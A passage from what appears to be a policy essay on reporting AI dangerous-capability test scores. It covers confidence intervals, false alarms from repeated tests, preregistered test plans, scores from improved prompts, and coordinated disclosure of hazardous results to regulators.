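Scores also vary by chance. If the test in the example has 100 independent tasks, a rise from 30% to 55% is far too large to be luck. But the 95% confidence interval for the new score runs from about 45% to 65%, so the developer can't be certain that the true figure is above 50%. It should still report the score and the interval, because the model has probably crossed the threshold and waiting for certainty would leave customers relying on the old figure, which is almost certainly too low.

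Frequent testing creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model's true rate is 47%. The model has about a 31% chance of reaching the threshold on a set of 100 fresh tasks, and about an 89% chance of reaching it at least once in six such tests. A rule that reacted to every crossing would therefore produce a false alarm for most models near a threshold. Developers could address this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them, which would also stop them from repeating a test until they got a score they liked. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance for similar reasons.

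Averaging suits repeated runs of the same method, but not results from different methods. If old prompts give 30% and new ones give 55%, the average of 42.5% matches neither method's result. An attacker will use whichever prompts work best, so the higher score matters more for safety.

The hardest objection is that disclosure could help criminals, since announcing that better prompts nearly double a model's hacking score reveals that such prompts exist. Kierans and colleagues point to coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity, where researchers typically report a flaw privately to the software maker and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. A developer could do much the same by telling the regulator at once and marking the old score as under review. If the developer needed more than 30 days to strengthen its safeguards, the regulator could postpone publication of the new score,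 but only until a fixed date, so that the company couldn't keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repair.

The public notice wouldn't need to include the prompts, tools or test questions. In biology, even an answer key can be dangerous, so it might go only to a specialist agency. Kolt and colleagues propose letting developers send the most hazardous information to some government bodies but not others. They also propose sharing information about risks with other developers, on condition that those developers contribute their own. This would help because prompts that reveal a hidden ability in one company's model may well work on its competitors' models too.
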